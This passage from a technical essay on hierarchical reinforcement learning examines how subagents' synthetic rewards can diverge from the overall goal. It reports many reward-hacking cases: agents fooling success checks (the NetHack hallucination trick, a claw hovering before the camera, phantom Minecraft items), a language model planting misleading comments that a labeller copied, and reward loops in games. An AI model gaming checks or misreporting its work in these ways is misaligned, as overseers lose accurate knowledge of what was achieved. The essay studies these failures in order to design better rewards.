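Finally, subagents can interfere with each other without diverging from the controlling agent's objective. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call a system "factored" if any change that improves one agent's own score, with everything else held fixed, also improves the result for the whole system. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives a stricter definition, in which the agent's score improves if and only if the system's result does.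 Under either definition, a factored system has no divergence, but its agents can still lower each other's scores by any amount. For example, if a mopping robot takes the only lift to reach a burst pipe, the robot that empties the bins loses reward, but the building is better off.

Wolpert and Tumer add that when no agent in a factored system can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the system as a whole is at a local maximum. That maximum may be well below the best result, so siblings can be stuck in a poor arrangement even when none of them is divergent.

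### How much value a hierarchy can lose

No bound on the loss can hold for every synthetic reward. In Dietterich's altered maze, L has no upper limit, so a recursively optimal policy can be arbitrarily worse than a hierarchically optimal one. The published bounds depend on assumptions about what the subagents can do and how well the controlling agent uses them. For example, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the value loss of a hierarchy by the best policy its top level can express.

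Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for systems in which the controlling agent picks a goal and the subagent turns it into actions. In the simplest version, there is a new goal at every step. Take any state and any action. If some goal makes the subagent do something with nearly the same effect, so that the probabilities of the next states differ by at most ε, the loss is at most

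2γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that any state can give. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the total variation distance, the largest disagreement about the chance of any event. The bound also assumes that rewards depend only on states and that the controlling agent chooses optimally, given how its subagent responds. A further theorem covers goals that last several steps.

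With γ at 0.99 and R_max at 1, the bound is 19,800 × ε. Two policies can then differ in value by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. To meet that condition, the subagent must be able to reproduce the effect of every possible action to within about one percentage point.

This is far more than most tasks need. In the two-door example, a robot with one subgoal per door loses nothing, but it fails the condition because neither subgoal will make it walk into a corner. Failing the condition is therefore weak evidence that a hierarchy loses much.

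A later bound is closer to the door problem. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, consider a controlling agent that plans on a simplified map, where each block might be a room. The map promises that certain orders lead from one block to another, with a certain probability, speed and reward. The bound makes two assumptions:

- From every point where a subagent may enter a block, it can keep the map's promises, falling short by at most α in reward and β in how often and how soon it reaches each neighbouring block. (Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.)
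- The map is optimistic, so it never promises less than a subagent could deliver. Without this, a map that promised nothing would pass.

The best plan on the map then loses at most

[α(1 − γ̄) + βN] / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)],

where N is the number of blocks and γ̄ is the map's own discount factor. The loss is zero if the subagents keep every promise exactly. Nobody has to optimise the system as a whole, but each subagent has to leave for the right block. Cipollone and colleagues train subagents to collect as much reward as they can subject to that constraint. A subagent that was free to pick the nearest door would not satisfy it.

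Some performance losses have nothing to do with any subagent's reward. Liu and Jing study a controlling agent that must wait for a subtask to finish before it can choose again. In their grid example, where every step carries a penalty of 1, the system trained and run under this rule takes 12 steps on average. The average falls to 11 when the same controlling agent can reconsider at every step, and to 8 when it is retrained to do so. The subagents are identical throughout, so their rewards don't explain the extra 4 steps. Reconsidering at every step is guaranteed not to hurt performance in hierarchies with two levels. With more levels it can make performance worse, partly because lower subtasks may pursue different rewards from those above them.

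### Two hard cases for the definition

Suppose the robot's arm is too weak to push open the west door. It can leave only by the east door, which is the right one, and the trip takes 9 steps. No available change raises the subagent's score and lowers the top-level return, so the pair is not divergent. Then an engineer fits a stronger arm, which lets the robot open the west door. Training finds this route, and the trip takes 13 steps. The pair is now divergent because the robot has become better at leaving rooms, although the reward function has not changed.

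The definition handles this case as long as one states which sub-policies count as available. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is a nontrivial, imperfect proxy that never conflicts with the true reward on that set. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen is an example. Limits on what a subagent can do may therefore make a flawed reward safe, but only while those limits last, and they can disappear suddenly. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that discovered cartwheeling and became so much faster that it broke the simulator. So a designer checking whether a synthetic reward is sound should score it on sub-policies the subagent has not yet mastered. For example, a person can write the west-door route by hand and compare the two scores before any robot is strong enough to take it.

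In the other case, the proxy agrees with the goal throughout training. Suppose every practice run starts 1 step from the west door and 9 from the east. The whole trip takes 11 steps by the west door and 13 by the east, so leaving quickly is also best for the top-level goal. As the subagent improves, both scores rise. After training, the robot starts work in the middle of the room, 3 steps from the west door and 5 from the east. It leaves by the west door, although the whole trip is now shorter by the east.

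J_top and J_sub are averages over starting situations, so the pair can be free of divergence in the practice runs but diverge at work. Unlike the robot that follows exit signs, this one is still pursuing exactly the reward it had in training. That reward was the same for all the doors, and no practice run revealed the omission.

Agreement can also break down as training continues, even if the situation stays the same, because earlier agreement covers only the sub-policies that training has already tried. Skalse and colleagues describe single agents whose true reward rises with the proxy at first, then collapses as the proxy keeps rising. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

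Statistics from the practice runs would not have revealed the problem with the doors. Varying the starting square would have revealed it, and comparing the subagent's final reward at each exit with the controlling agent's value for that exit might have too. But if the subagent has always left by the west door, the controlling agent has no experience for estimating the east door's value.

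## How optimising a subgoal can defeat the goal it was meant to serve

The robot that takes the wrong door still achieves its subgoal of leaving the room. A subagent can also collect its synthetic reward without achieving its subgoal, because the reward depends on a test of completion that may be wrong.

### Passing the test without the result

Suppose the internal critic uses the robot's camera to check for coffee on the floor. Mopping up the spill takes three hundred steps, while covering it with a doormat takes twenty. The camera shows a clean floor in both cases, so the subagent receives a reward of 1 either way, but it receives the reward sooner by covering the spill. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the reward is worth 0.83 at the outset if the subagent covers the spill and 0.05 if it mops, so training favours covering the spill.

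*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes an example from Minecraft. OpenAI researchers first trained an agent on videos of people playing, then rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to better tools. A player needs a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears without having been crafted. This phantom item uses no materials and cannot be used, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned the trick, never had a real crafting table, and so could not make the pickaxe.

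Another version of the agent, pretrained only on the opening minutes of human games, did not develop this habit. The researchers thought it had a firmer grasp of ordinary crafting. An agent that already makes advanced tools also has a reason to avoid the habit, since with a phantom table it would miss all the later rewards. This deterrent works because one agent collects every reward in the chain. A subagent rewarded only for obtaining a crafting table would lose nothing when the pickaxe could not be crafted. The controlling agent would lose reward, and it might wrongly learn that crafting tables are useless.

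A better judge does not always solve the problem. In another case in the collection, people watched videos of a robot claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see. Elsewhere, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model added comments listing skills the code did not need, and the second copied those skills into its labels. Hiding the comments from the labeller fixed the problem. The same weakness could affect any critic that relies on a subagent's own account of its work.

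### Costs that the synthetic reward leaves out

A subagent can also achieve its subgoal exactly as specified but leave the rest of the system worse off. Suppose the robot can mop a spill in 10 steps at full power, using 15% of its battery, or in 20 steps at low power, using 5%. The subagent receives a reward of 1 when the floor is dry. The discounted reward is 0.91 at full power and 0.83 at low power, so the subagent learns to use full power. The robot then cleans 6 spills on one charge instead of 20.

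Common designs do not penalise a subagent for the side effects of reaching its subgoal. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021), existing methods reward a subagent for being close to the subgoal or moving in the right direction, or penalise every action that does not immediately achieve the subgoal. In *MGHRL* (2019), for example, a robot arm's subagent receives a reward of 0 if the gripper comes within a set distance of the target position and −1 otherwise, whether or not the overall task succeeds. This reward gives the subagent a reason to be quick, but none to save power or avoid knocking over nearby objects.

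Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, measured the effect of leaving collisions out of a skill's reward. Their simulated robot did household jobs such as taking a bowl from a drawer to a table and putting a piece of fruit in it. A planner with perfect knowledge listed the subtasks in order, and separate skills for navigating, picking, placing, opening and closing carried them out. Each skill was trained by reinforcement learning on its own reward. The navigation skill was rewarded for approaching a target point, facing the right way and arriving, with a small penalty for each step. Its reward didn't account for collisions until the researchers added a penalty based on the force of each impact.

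| Skills for handling objects | Layouts | Whole tasks completed, no collision penalty | With collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's base stays still | Familiar | 57.4% | 65.2% |
| Robot's base stays still | New | 31.1% | 44.6% |
| Robot's base can move | Familiar | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| Robot's base can move | New | 36.2% | 49.2% |

A robot that ignores collisions might knock the fridge shut just before it has to put something inside. The navigation skill still succeeds by its own standard, but the next skill fails. The collision penalty helped much more in new layouts, where success rose by about 13 points.

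This comes close to demonstrating divergence in a hierarchy. The navigation skill loses reward with every step, so a detour round an open fridge door lowers its score, and careless driving probably raised it. But the comparison measures only performance on the whole task, and the results would look much the same if collisions had merely had no effect on the skill's score. The harm from the omission was also small compared with the benefit of the hierarchy, since a flat agent trained on a combination of the skills' rewards completed only 1.8% of the tasks.

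### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Designers often add a reward for a useful intermediate step so that an agent learns faster. Consider a delivery robot that earns 10 per delivery. Each delivery takes a cycle of N steps, one of which the robot spends at a charging dock. To make sure that it charges, the designer adds a bonus b for every step at the dock. A robot that keeps delivering averages (10 + b)/N per step, while a robot that never leaves the dock averages b. Staying docked is better once

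b > 10/(N − 1).

With a cycle of 10 steps, the robot stops making deliveries if the bonus exceeds 1.11. With a cycle of 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.01, a thousandth of the reward for a delivery. Discounting lowers the threshold for the long cycle much further. If γ is 0.99 and the delivery comes at the end of the cycle, a bonus of about 0.000004 is enough to keep the robot at the dock.

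Giving the bonus only on arrival can still fail, because the robot can roll off the dock and back on, collecting b every two steps. When b exceeds 20/(N − 2), which is still only about 0.02 for the long cycle, this yields more reward than delivering. A sounder fix is to take the bonus back when the robot leaves, which is roughly the idea behind potential-based shaping.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the same problem in a model with three states:

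- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, so it waits 1/ε steps on average.
- At the instrumental goal, a means to an end, the reward is −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
- At the terminal goal, which is what people want for its own sake, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

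The best policy always moves on and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is about 0.19 with M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal forever and averages −1.

Marklund and colleagues then train the agent on a proxy that mixes the true reward r with the value V of each state under the best policy. Up to a change of scale and an added constant, the proxy is

(1 − β) r + βV,

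where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. The instrumental goal has a negative reward but a high value, because the large reward is one step away. In the example with M at 20, its value is 18.6 higher than that of the common state. Even a small share of that value can turn the −1 into a positive reward that the agent can collect at every step.

Their theorem covers any minimum degree of conflation above zero. If M is then large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal under the proxy ends up staying at the instrumental goal, where its true average is −1, the worst possible. The degree of conflation needed for this depends on the environment. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.06, but with M at 1,000 and ε at 0.001, a β of about 0.002 is enough.

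Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment susceptible to this problem. It has high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and it has high-value states that the agent can visit often but that yield well below the average reward. The delivery robot's world has both properties, since deliveries come at most once every N steps and the dock is always available. The theorem covers only the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely, but think real proxies will seldom fit their formula exactly.

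Reward and value can be conflated even when nobody adds a bonus by hand. People who compare two clips of an agent's behaviour tend to prefer the one that leaves it better placed to earn reward later, so their choices partly reflect value. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, a common method of learning rewards from choices recovers the value function plus a constant. They point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of the ladder on the way to the key and stayed there.

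The same value function gives a subagent the right incentive when the system gives the value as a reward only once, at the end of a subtask, as in the two-door example. The harm comes from giving that reward repeatedly. An option that ends when the subgoal is complete therefore gives some protection, because the subagent can't stay and collect the reward again. The protection fails if the reward comes before completion. A subagent that earns a positive reward at each step for being near its subgoal may earn the most by staying just short of it until time runs out.

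Agents without a hierarchy have found many such loops. Dharna and colleagues retell one from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In *StarCraft II*, agents rewarded for damaging enemy units learned to let some units' shields grow back so that they could damage the shields again.

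### Rewards that go wrong only in combination

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that two rewards that each led to acceptable play in NetHack produced a strange result when added together. They trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The task reward was 50 for standing next to the Oracle and 0 otherwise. The second reward came from a model trained on the choices of the language model Llama 2, which compared pairs of game messages and chose the one that suggested better play. This reward model favoured events such as opening doors, killing monsters and going downstairs.

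Agents trained on the task's reward alone made no meaningful progress. Agents trained on the language model's reward alone played cautiously, fought more monsters and lived longer. Agents trained on both completed the task about 30% of the time, but almost never went beyond the first level. Nobody had previously reported real progress on the task without using human demonstrations.

Instead of finding the Oracle, the agent waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed and ate the mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. It then stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The success check looked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent's, so it declared the task complete.

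Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", though the two rewards may not both have been harmless alone. The Oracle check was faulty from the start, but agents trained on it alone were too weak to exploit it. D'Oro, who co-led the project, similarly says in a separate account that the problem arises when one of the rewards gives the agent more capabilities.

The trick also depended on the wording of the instructions to Llama 2. When the researchers reworded them without much changing their meaning, the agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. In a version of the task that counts success only when the agent is not hallucinating, the agent still succeeded, but less often.

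Later work has confirmed that the loophole exists but has not closed it. Dharna and colleagues put the success rate at 40% and note that earlier algorithms had not uncovered the loophole. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes new agents trained on the same task and acknowledges that reward hacking can solve it. A high success rate on this task is therefore weak evidence that an agent found the Oracle.

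The NetHack agent had only one level of control, so the finding is evidence about synthetic rewards, not about hierarchy. It is still relevant to subagents that learn from a sum of rewards, such as those in MAXQ.

A summed reward can also fail when every part measures something real. Suppose a model doing mathematics earns 1 point each for a correct answer, the right format and the right length. A wrong answer with the right format and length scores 2, while a correct answer with neither scores 1. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong answers with the right format and length quickly became dominant in training with fixed weights. In a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), training on a weighted sum improved the use of sources and reduced cost and repetition, but the share of exactly correct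 answers fell. Format and cost are easier to improve than correctness, so training improved them first.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that each extra reward term generally gives a policy something new to exploit. When successive steps each receive a reward, one remedy it describes is to judge the remaining steps of an attempt by their lowest reward instead of their total, so that many good steps cannot make up for a bad one.

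Controlling agents are vulnerable too. Gandhi and colleagues found that their delegator launched needless subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the same behaviour in orchestrators whose reward includes a bonus for working in parallel. The designers of one system, Kimi, countered this with another reward term and a measure that distinguishes real parallel progress from needless work.

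### Subgoals reached, goals missed

Clear cases from systems with two real levels are hard to find. Besides the household robot that ignored collisions, the most detailed is in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). In its simulated homes, a controlling agent calls skills such as moving to an object, picking it up or opening a door. Every 200 steps, a vision-language model checks the camera images to determine whether the current skill's task is complete.

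The skills mostly worked when tested one at a time, from starting positions taken from human demonstrations. Opening a door succeeded in 7 of 7 trials, picking up an object in 28 of 29, and moving to an object in 27 of 35. The controlling agent then ran the same skills in sequence on ten household tasks, three times each. On average, a run completed 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan, and almost no run completed the task.

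In some of these failures, the robot reaches a subgoal at the expense of the goal. It may move to where it can see a can but not reach it, or open a door in a way that hides the next object from view. In one task, the robot could complete the planned sequence for turning on a radio without the simulator registering the radio as on. When Rui and colleagues tightened the test for a completed move by requiring the target to be within arm's reach, the check detected 12 more cases in which the robot was not ready for the next skill. The robot made 25 more attempts to reposition itself and now succeeded at the radio task.

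Most of the failures instead occurred because a skill started from an awkward position not encountered in training and ran out of time before reaching its subgoal. These failures reflect limited ability rather than divergent goals. The skills had also learned by imitating demonstrations, so they had no synthetic reward to exploit.

Long chains of skills can fail even when no subagent's goal diverges. If ten skills each succeed 90% of the time, independently of each other, all ten will succeed in only 35% of runs. Compounding errors hurt the performance of the household robots in *Habitat 2.0* (2021), which Gu and colleagues built on, even though the separate skills worked reasonably well. A low success rate for the whole task is therefore weak evidence of divergence unless researchers also check whether the subagents passed their own tests.

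*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes a system in which pursuing subgoals did not defeat the overall goal. A robot learned to reach for an object, grasp it and lift it as three separate skills, and moved on to the next skill when the current one passed a success test. The chain of skills completed 86% of 450 test runs, against 91% for a flat agent. It needed about a third fewer training steps and was more dependable, with a 67% success rate from its worst training run, compared with zero from the flat agent's worst. All 64 failures happened because a skill failed its own test. No run could pass every test and still miss the goal, since the last test was whether the robot had lifted the object.

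Weaker evidence comes from Lee (2022), which trained a single-level agent in grid worlds to pass through user-chosen points on its way to a target. In one case, the agent never learned to reach the target during training, yet it later passed through nearly all the points it was given. In a harder grid with keys and doors, agents following subgoals took longer routes and sometimes crossed squares with a 10-point penalty. Lee suggests that the agents were confused about which of several nearby destinations to head for, so this may have been a failure of learning rather than a well-learned policy with the wrong aim.

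### Would ordinary testing find these failures?

A sceptic could say, with good reason, that all of these are ordinary mistakes in reward design, which engineers find by testing and then fix. D'Oro's team found the hallucination trick by watching the agent play, and one extra condition ruled it out. A collision penalty made the household robot more reliable.

Tools for finding such mistakes are also improving. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, raise a language model's reward by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its weights. When the model finds an exploit, the new instructions describe it in plain language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour and kept the legitimate gains.

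But a fix blocks only the exploits already found. After the researchers stopped the *StarCraft II* agents from farming shields, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Marklund and colleagues make the same point with an imagined AI therapist. Its reward favours having patients resist a compulsion for a minute, so it repeats that exercise forever and never cures anyone. The provider would surely notice and correct this, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step.

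Two recent papers treat the problem as inherent in optimising a proxy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes worsened it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that such failures are inevitable when a simple measure stands in for a complicated aim. Neither claim is about hierarchies. They suggest that better testing will not eliminate the problem, though it may still be manageable in a particular system.

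A hierarchy's small subtasks make testing easier, and a log of which skill was running helps engineers locate a failure. But testing each skill alone misses problems that arise when one skill hands off to another, and the number of possible hand-offs grows quickly as skills are added. The nine skills in the library of Rui and colleagues can follow one another in 72 different pairs, not counting variations in the rooms and objects involved.

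Testing the whole task catches many of these problems if the final check is sound. When a robot knocks the fridge shut, the groceries stay on the counter and the task visibly fails. In the Oracle task, the agent had fooled the final check itself, so the measured success rate went up.

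## How much of the top-level goal a subagent's reward should contain

The household robot that ignored collisions did better once its navigation reward accounted for them. That reward still covered only part of what the whole task needed, and a designer could keep adding to it until it matched the top-level reward. Researchers have tried both that and hiding the top-level goal from subagents completely, and each approach has some experimental support.

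### Hiding the goal

In the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* modelled a learning system on a fiefdom. Each controlling agent has complete power over the subagent below it and answers only to the level above.

Under reward hiding, a controlling agent rewards its subagent for reaching the subgoal it was assigned, whether or not doing so helps achieve a higher-level goal. A subagent that misses its subgoal earns nothing, even if it accidentally achieves the controlling agent's own goal.

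The case for reward hiding is strongest early in training, when most orders are bad. If a subagent's reward depended on the top-level result, the subagent would learn little until it received useful orders. But the controlling agent can't learn which orders are useful while the subagent is still too incompetent to carry them out. Reward hiding avoids this problem because a subagent can learn to go east before the controlling agent has learned whether going east is useful.

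Dayan and Hinton also hide information, which keeps each learning problem small. A subagent has no access to the task its controlling agent received from above, and a controlling agent observes the world only in the coarse units its orders refer to.

Dayan and Hinton tested the feudal design on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on. A controlling agent could order a move to a neighbouring block or a search of the current one. The feudal system was slower than a flat learner at first, because many of its moves failed to carry out orders, but it later learned much faster. When they moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old location but then explored efficiently, because it had already learned how to get around the maze. They made little effort to tune the learning settings and advise caution about the results.

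The trained system also took some detours. At one square it went north when south was better, which Dayan and Hinton attributed to how the blocks divided the maze. An order to enter the next block does not specify where to cross into it, so a subagent can make the same mistake as the robot that leaves by the nearest door.

Dayan and Hinton recognised that hiding the goal from subagents has drawbacks. Each subagent has to learn to carry out every order it might receive, including useless ones, so the design suits environments where the task keeps changing. A subagent that knew more about the higher-level task could also sometimes do better by bypassing its controlling agent. But if every subagent had all the relevant information, each would face a problem as large as the original, and there would be no benefit to dividing the task.

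Some later methods train subagents before there is any task to hide. Klissarov and colleagues describe one called Diversity Is All You Need, in which a skill z earns the reward

log q(z|s) − log p(z)

in state s. Here p(z) is the probability that the system picks the skill, and q(z|s) is a classifier's estimate, from the state alone, of the probability that this skill is running. A skill therefore earns most in states that other skills rarely visit. Such skills don't depend on any particular task, but their effects can be so unpredictable that they are hard to chain together. A successor method adds a reward for predictable effects.

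### Mixing the two rewards

A subagent can also earn reward both for obeying and for the top-level result. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept the feudal structure but trained the subagent to maximise

R + αRᴵ,

where R is the return from the game, Rᴵ is the return from following the controlling agent's goals, and α is a weight between 0 and 1.

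Each goal is a direction in the network's internal representation of the game. The synthetic reward compares how the state has changed over the last ten steps with the directions the controlling agent gave during that time. It is 1 if the state moved exactly in those directions and −1 if it moved the opposite way. The controlling agent learns only from the game's reward.

In the two-door example with mixed rewards, going west scores −13 for the whole trip and −3α for leaving the room, while going east scores −9 and −5α. East has the higher total as long as α is below 2. In general, a change that lowers the top-level return still raises the subagent's total reward if α times the gain in synthetic return is larger than the top-level loss. A smaller α therefore rules out more of these harmful changes, but some can remain at any value above zero.

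Vezhnevets and colleagues compared the mixed reward on Atari games with a purely feudal version, whose subagent received only the synthetic reward. The purely feudal version did better than their other variants but worse than the full system, which is direct evidence against strict reward hiding, at least for this network. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the mixed system solved the first room in under 200 million steps, compared with over 300 million for a flat agent with memory, and later scored up to 2,600 points. The flat agent did better in *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. These learning curves show the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they show how well each method can perform when well tuned.

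The top-level reward included in the subagent's objective was also mostly short-term. In most of the games, the subagent's discount factor was 0.95, so a reward 100 steps away carried 0.6% of the weight of an immediate one. The controlling agent's discount factor was 0.95 or 0.99.

The best weight varies. In *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, agents with a high α tended to score better, while in other games the best α could be below 1. *When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) found a narrow optimum in a small reasoning model that solves grid puzzles. The model's slow module gives its fast module a direction every few steps, and the training loss is the ordinary puzzle loss plus a penalty for straying from that direction. A weight of 0.05 on the penalty worked best. At 0.10 the benefit had almost disappeared, and from 0.20 upwards the model did worse than without subgoals. Even the best setting helped only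 a little. With a new direction every four steps, the training loss over five runs averaged 1.601, with a standard deviation of 0.048, against 1.640 without subgoals.

*Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also adds the environment's reward to the synthetic reward at each level. It keeps the synthetic reward from going below zero so that subagents are not penalized for failing to follow commands early in training.

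### Sharing the whole goal

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) uses no synthetic rewards. The designer chooses only the number of options, which are sub-policies with stopping conditions. The options and the policy that chooses between them learn together from the top-level return, so a subagent's objective cannot diverge from the top-level one.

This system learned from scratch about as fast as flat agents on the grid of four rooms, and it recovered faster than they did when the goal moved after 1,000 episodes. However, the top-level return does not reward a system for keeping its hierarchy.

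To see why, write Q(s, o) for the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) for the value of stopping and letting the controlling agent choose again. Training makes the option more likely to stop when

Q(s, o) − V(s)

is negative and less likely when it is positive. But if the controlling agent always chooses the best option, V(s) is the highest value that any option has in that state. The difference can then be zero or negative but never positive, so training can push options towards stopping but never towards continuing. An option that stops after every step is just a single action.

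Bacon and colleagues saw their options shrink in this way and added a margin of 0.01 to the difference to counteract it. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe another way such systems collapse, in which one option learns the whole task and the others are no longer used. In both cases, divergence disappears only because the system no longer delegates.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave a more principled reason for the margin. Choosing takes computing time, so they penalize the system by a "deliberation cost" η each time it switches. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is η per step for an option that stops at every step, and about 0.11η for one that continues nine times out of ten. The penalty also reintroduces a little divergence from the original task, because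 an option may keep running when another would be better by less than η.

The system also cannot learn the right charge directly from the return. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, point out that any charge lowers the return, so direct optimisation drives the charge to zero. They instead train the charge to match the amount by which the current option is worth more than the best alternative, with a minimum of zero. If the value estimates are right, the system has no incentive to persist with an inferior option. They tested this on a game in which a ball must get past obstacles to reach a target. In the first ten episodes after the target moved, their system succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a system with a fixed charge.

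Sharing the top-level goal also brings back the credit assignment problem that hierarchy was supposed to ease, because each subagent has to learn from an outcome that depends on all the other subagents. Two findings fit this explanation. In Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game, subagents did worse with a copy of the top-level reward, and Henaff and colleagues' NetHack system needed separate rewards to beat a flat agent.

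FeUdal Networks also scored far higher than option-critic in some Atari games, with over 20 times the score in *Asterix*, but they used a stronger learning algorithm. In a fairer comparison, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a version of the same network without a synthetic reward, and it performed significantly worse than the full system.

### Deriving the reward from the controlling agent's value

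A subagent can receive frequent rewards that still add up to the top-level goal. The method builds on potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each step from s to the next state s′.

Suppose a robot goes round a loop of three squares with potentials 2, 5 and 3, and γ is 1. Its bonuses are +3, −2 and −1, which sum to zero. Over any path of n steps, the potentials in between cancel in the same way, and the discounted bonuses add up to

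γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

When γ is below 1, the bonuses from one trip round the loop no longer sum to exactly zero. But if the potentials are bounded, the first term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the bonuses total −Φ(s₀) for every endless course of action. They therefore cannot change which policy is best, and a robot gains nothing by rolling on and off its charging dock.

But a subtask usually ends, which leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the subagent's return. This term depends on where and when the subtask ended. If the potential is zero at every stopping state, the term vanishes and the best sub-policy stays the same, even if the original reward was bad, so the robot that preferred the west door still prefers it. If the potential is nonzero at some stopping state, the term acts as a final reward there. For example, when the potential measures closeness to the subgoal and the subtask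 has a time limit, the robot earns something for ending up nearby.

A designer can use this remainder deliberately by making the potential equal to the controlling agent's value. In the two-door example, that value is −9 at the robot's starting square, −10 at the west door and −4 at the east door. With γ at 1, the scores are:

| Door | Reward for steps in the room | Sum of bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
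| West | −3 | −10 + 9 = −1 | −4 |
| East | −5 | −4 + 9 = 5 | 0 |

The gap of 4 equals the four extra steps the west door adds to the whole trip, and the robot receives this information while still in the room. The reward plus its bonus, r + γV(s′) − V(s), estimates the advantage, the reinforcement learning term for how much better a choice turned out than the value function predicted.

Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used advantages to train teams of agents. A top-level controlling agent sends goals to intermediate agents, which send goals to the subagents that act. Each acting subagent's reward is the advantage of the goal it was given, spread evenly over the steps the goal lasts. The intermediate agents' reward is a share of the top-level advantage plus the environment's reward.

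The lowest subagents' reward does not depend on whether they obeyed. It is higher when the goal leads to a better outcome than expected, so this scheme is close to the opposite of reward hiding, even though these subagents never receive the environment's reward directly.

Marzi and colleagues prove that maximising the return at any one level also maximises the return on the whole task. The proof adds up the advantages along a run. The values in between cancel as the potentials did, leaving the total reward minus a starting value that the new policy cannot change. The theorem has several assumptions:

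- Each level learns while the policies at the other levels stay fixed.
- The discount factors are close to 1, and goals do not last too long.
- All the agents have the same kinds of observations, actions and rewards.
- The hierarchy stays as it was at the start of the run.
- If there are more than two levels, the agents have a common goal.

The condition on discounting is stricter than it sounds because a subagent discounts at every step, while the level above discounts only once per goal. If both use a factor of 0.99 and each goal lasts five steps, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its undiscounted value for the subagent and 82% for the level above. In their experiments, Marzi and colleagues also broke the first assumption by training all the levels at once, which had made learning more efficient in earlier work they cite.

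In one experiment, ten agents gathered food on a grid. An agent could eat the food for an immediate reward or deliver it to a landmark, which earned nothing at the time but prolonged the game for everyone. On the hardest version, the three other methods learned to maximise individual reward, and only the hierarchical system consistently did well. In *StarCraft* battles where all agents shared one reward, the hierarchical system performed about as well as simpler methods but took longer to learn.

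In an exploration task, Marzi and colleagues also tried giving the lowest subagents the environment's reward. It didn't improve performance, and the subagents learned faster without it. This seems to conflict with FeUdal Networks, where the subagent does better when it receives the game's reward. The results probably differ because a subagent in FeUdal Networks earns the same synthetic reward for following a direction wherever it leads, while the advantage that Marzi and colleagues use as a reward already reflects the top-level result.

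Skill chaining, which Klissarov and colleagues describe, passes down less information. The system learns its skills backwards from the goal and rewards each skill for ending in a state where the next skill is likely to succeed. This addresses failures like the household robot stopping where it could see a can but not reach it. But the reward is the same for all such states, even if some make the rest of the task much longer. The agent also needs another way to reach the goal the first time, such as human demonstrations.

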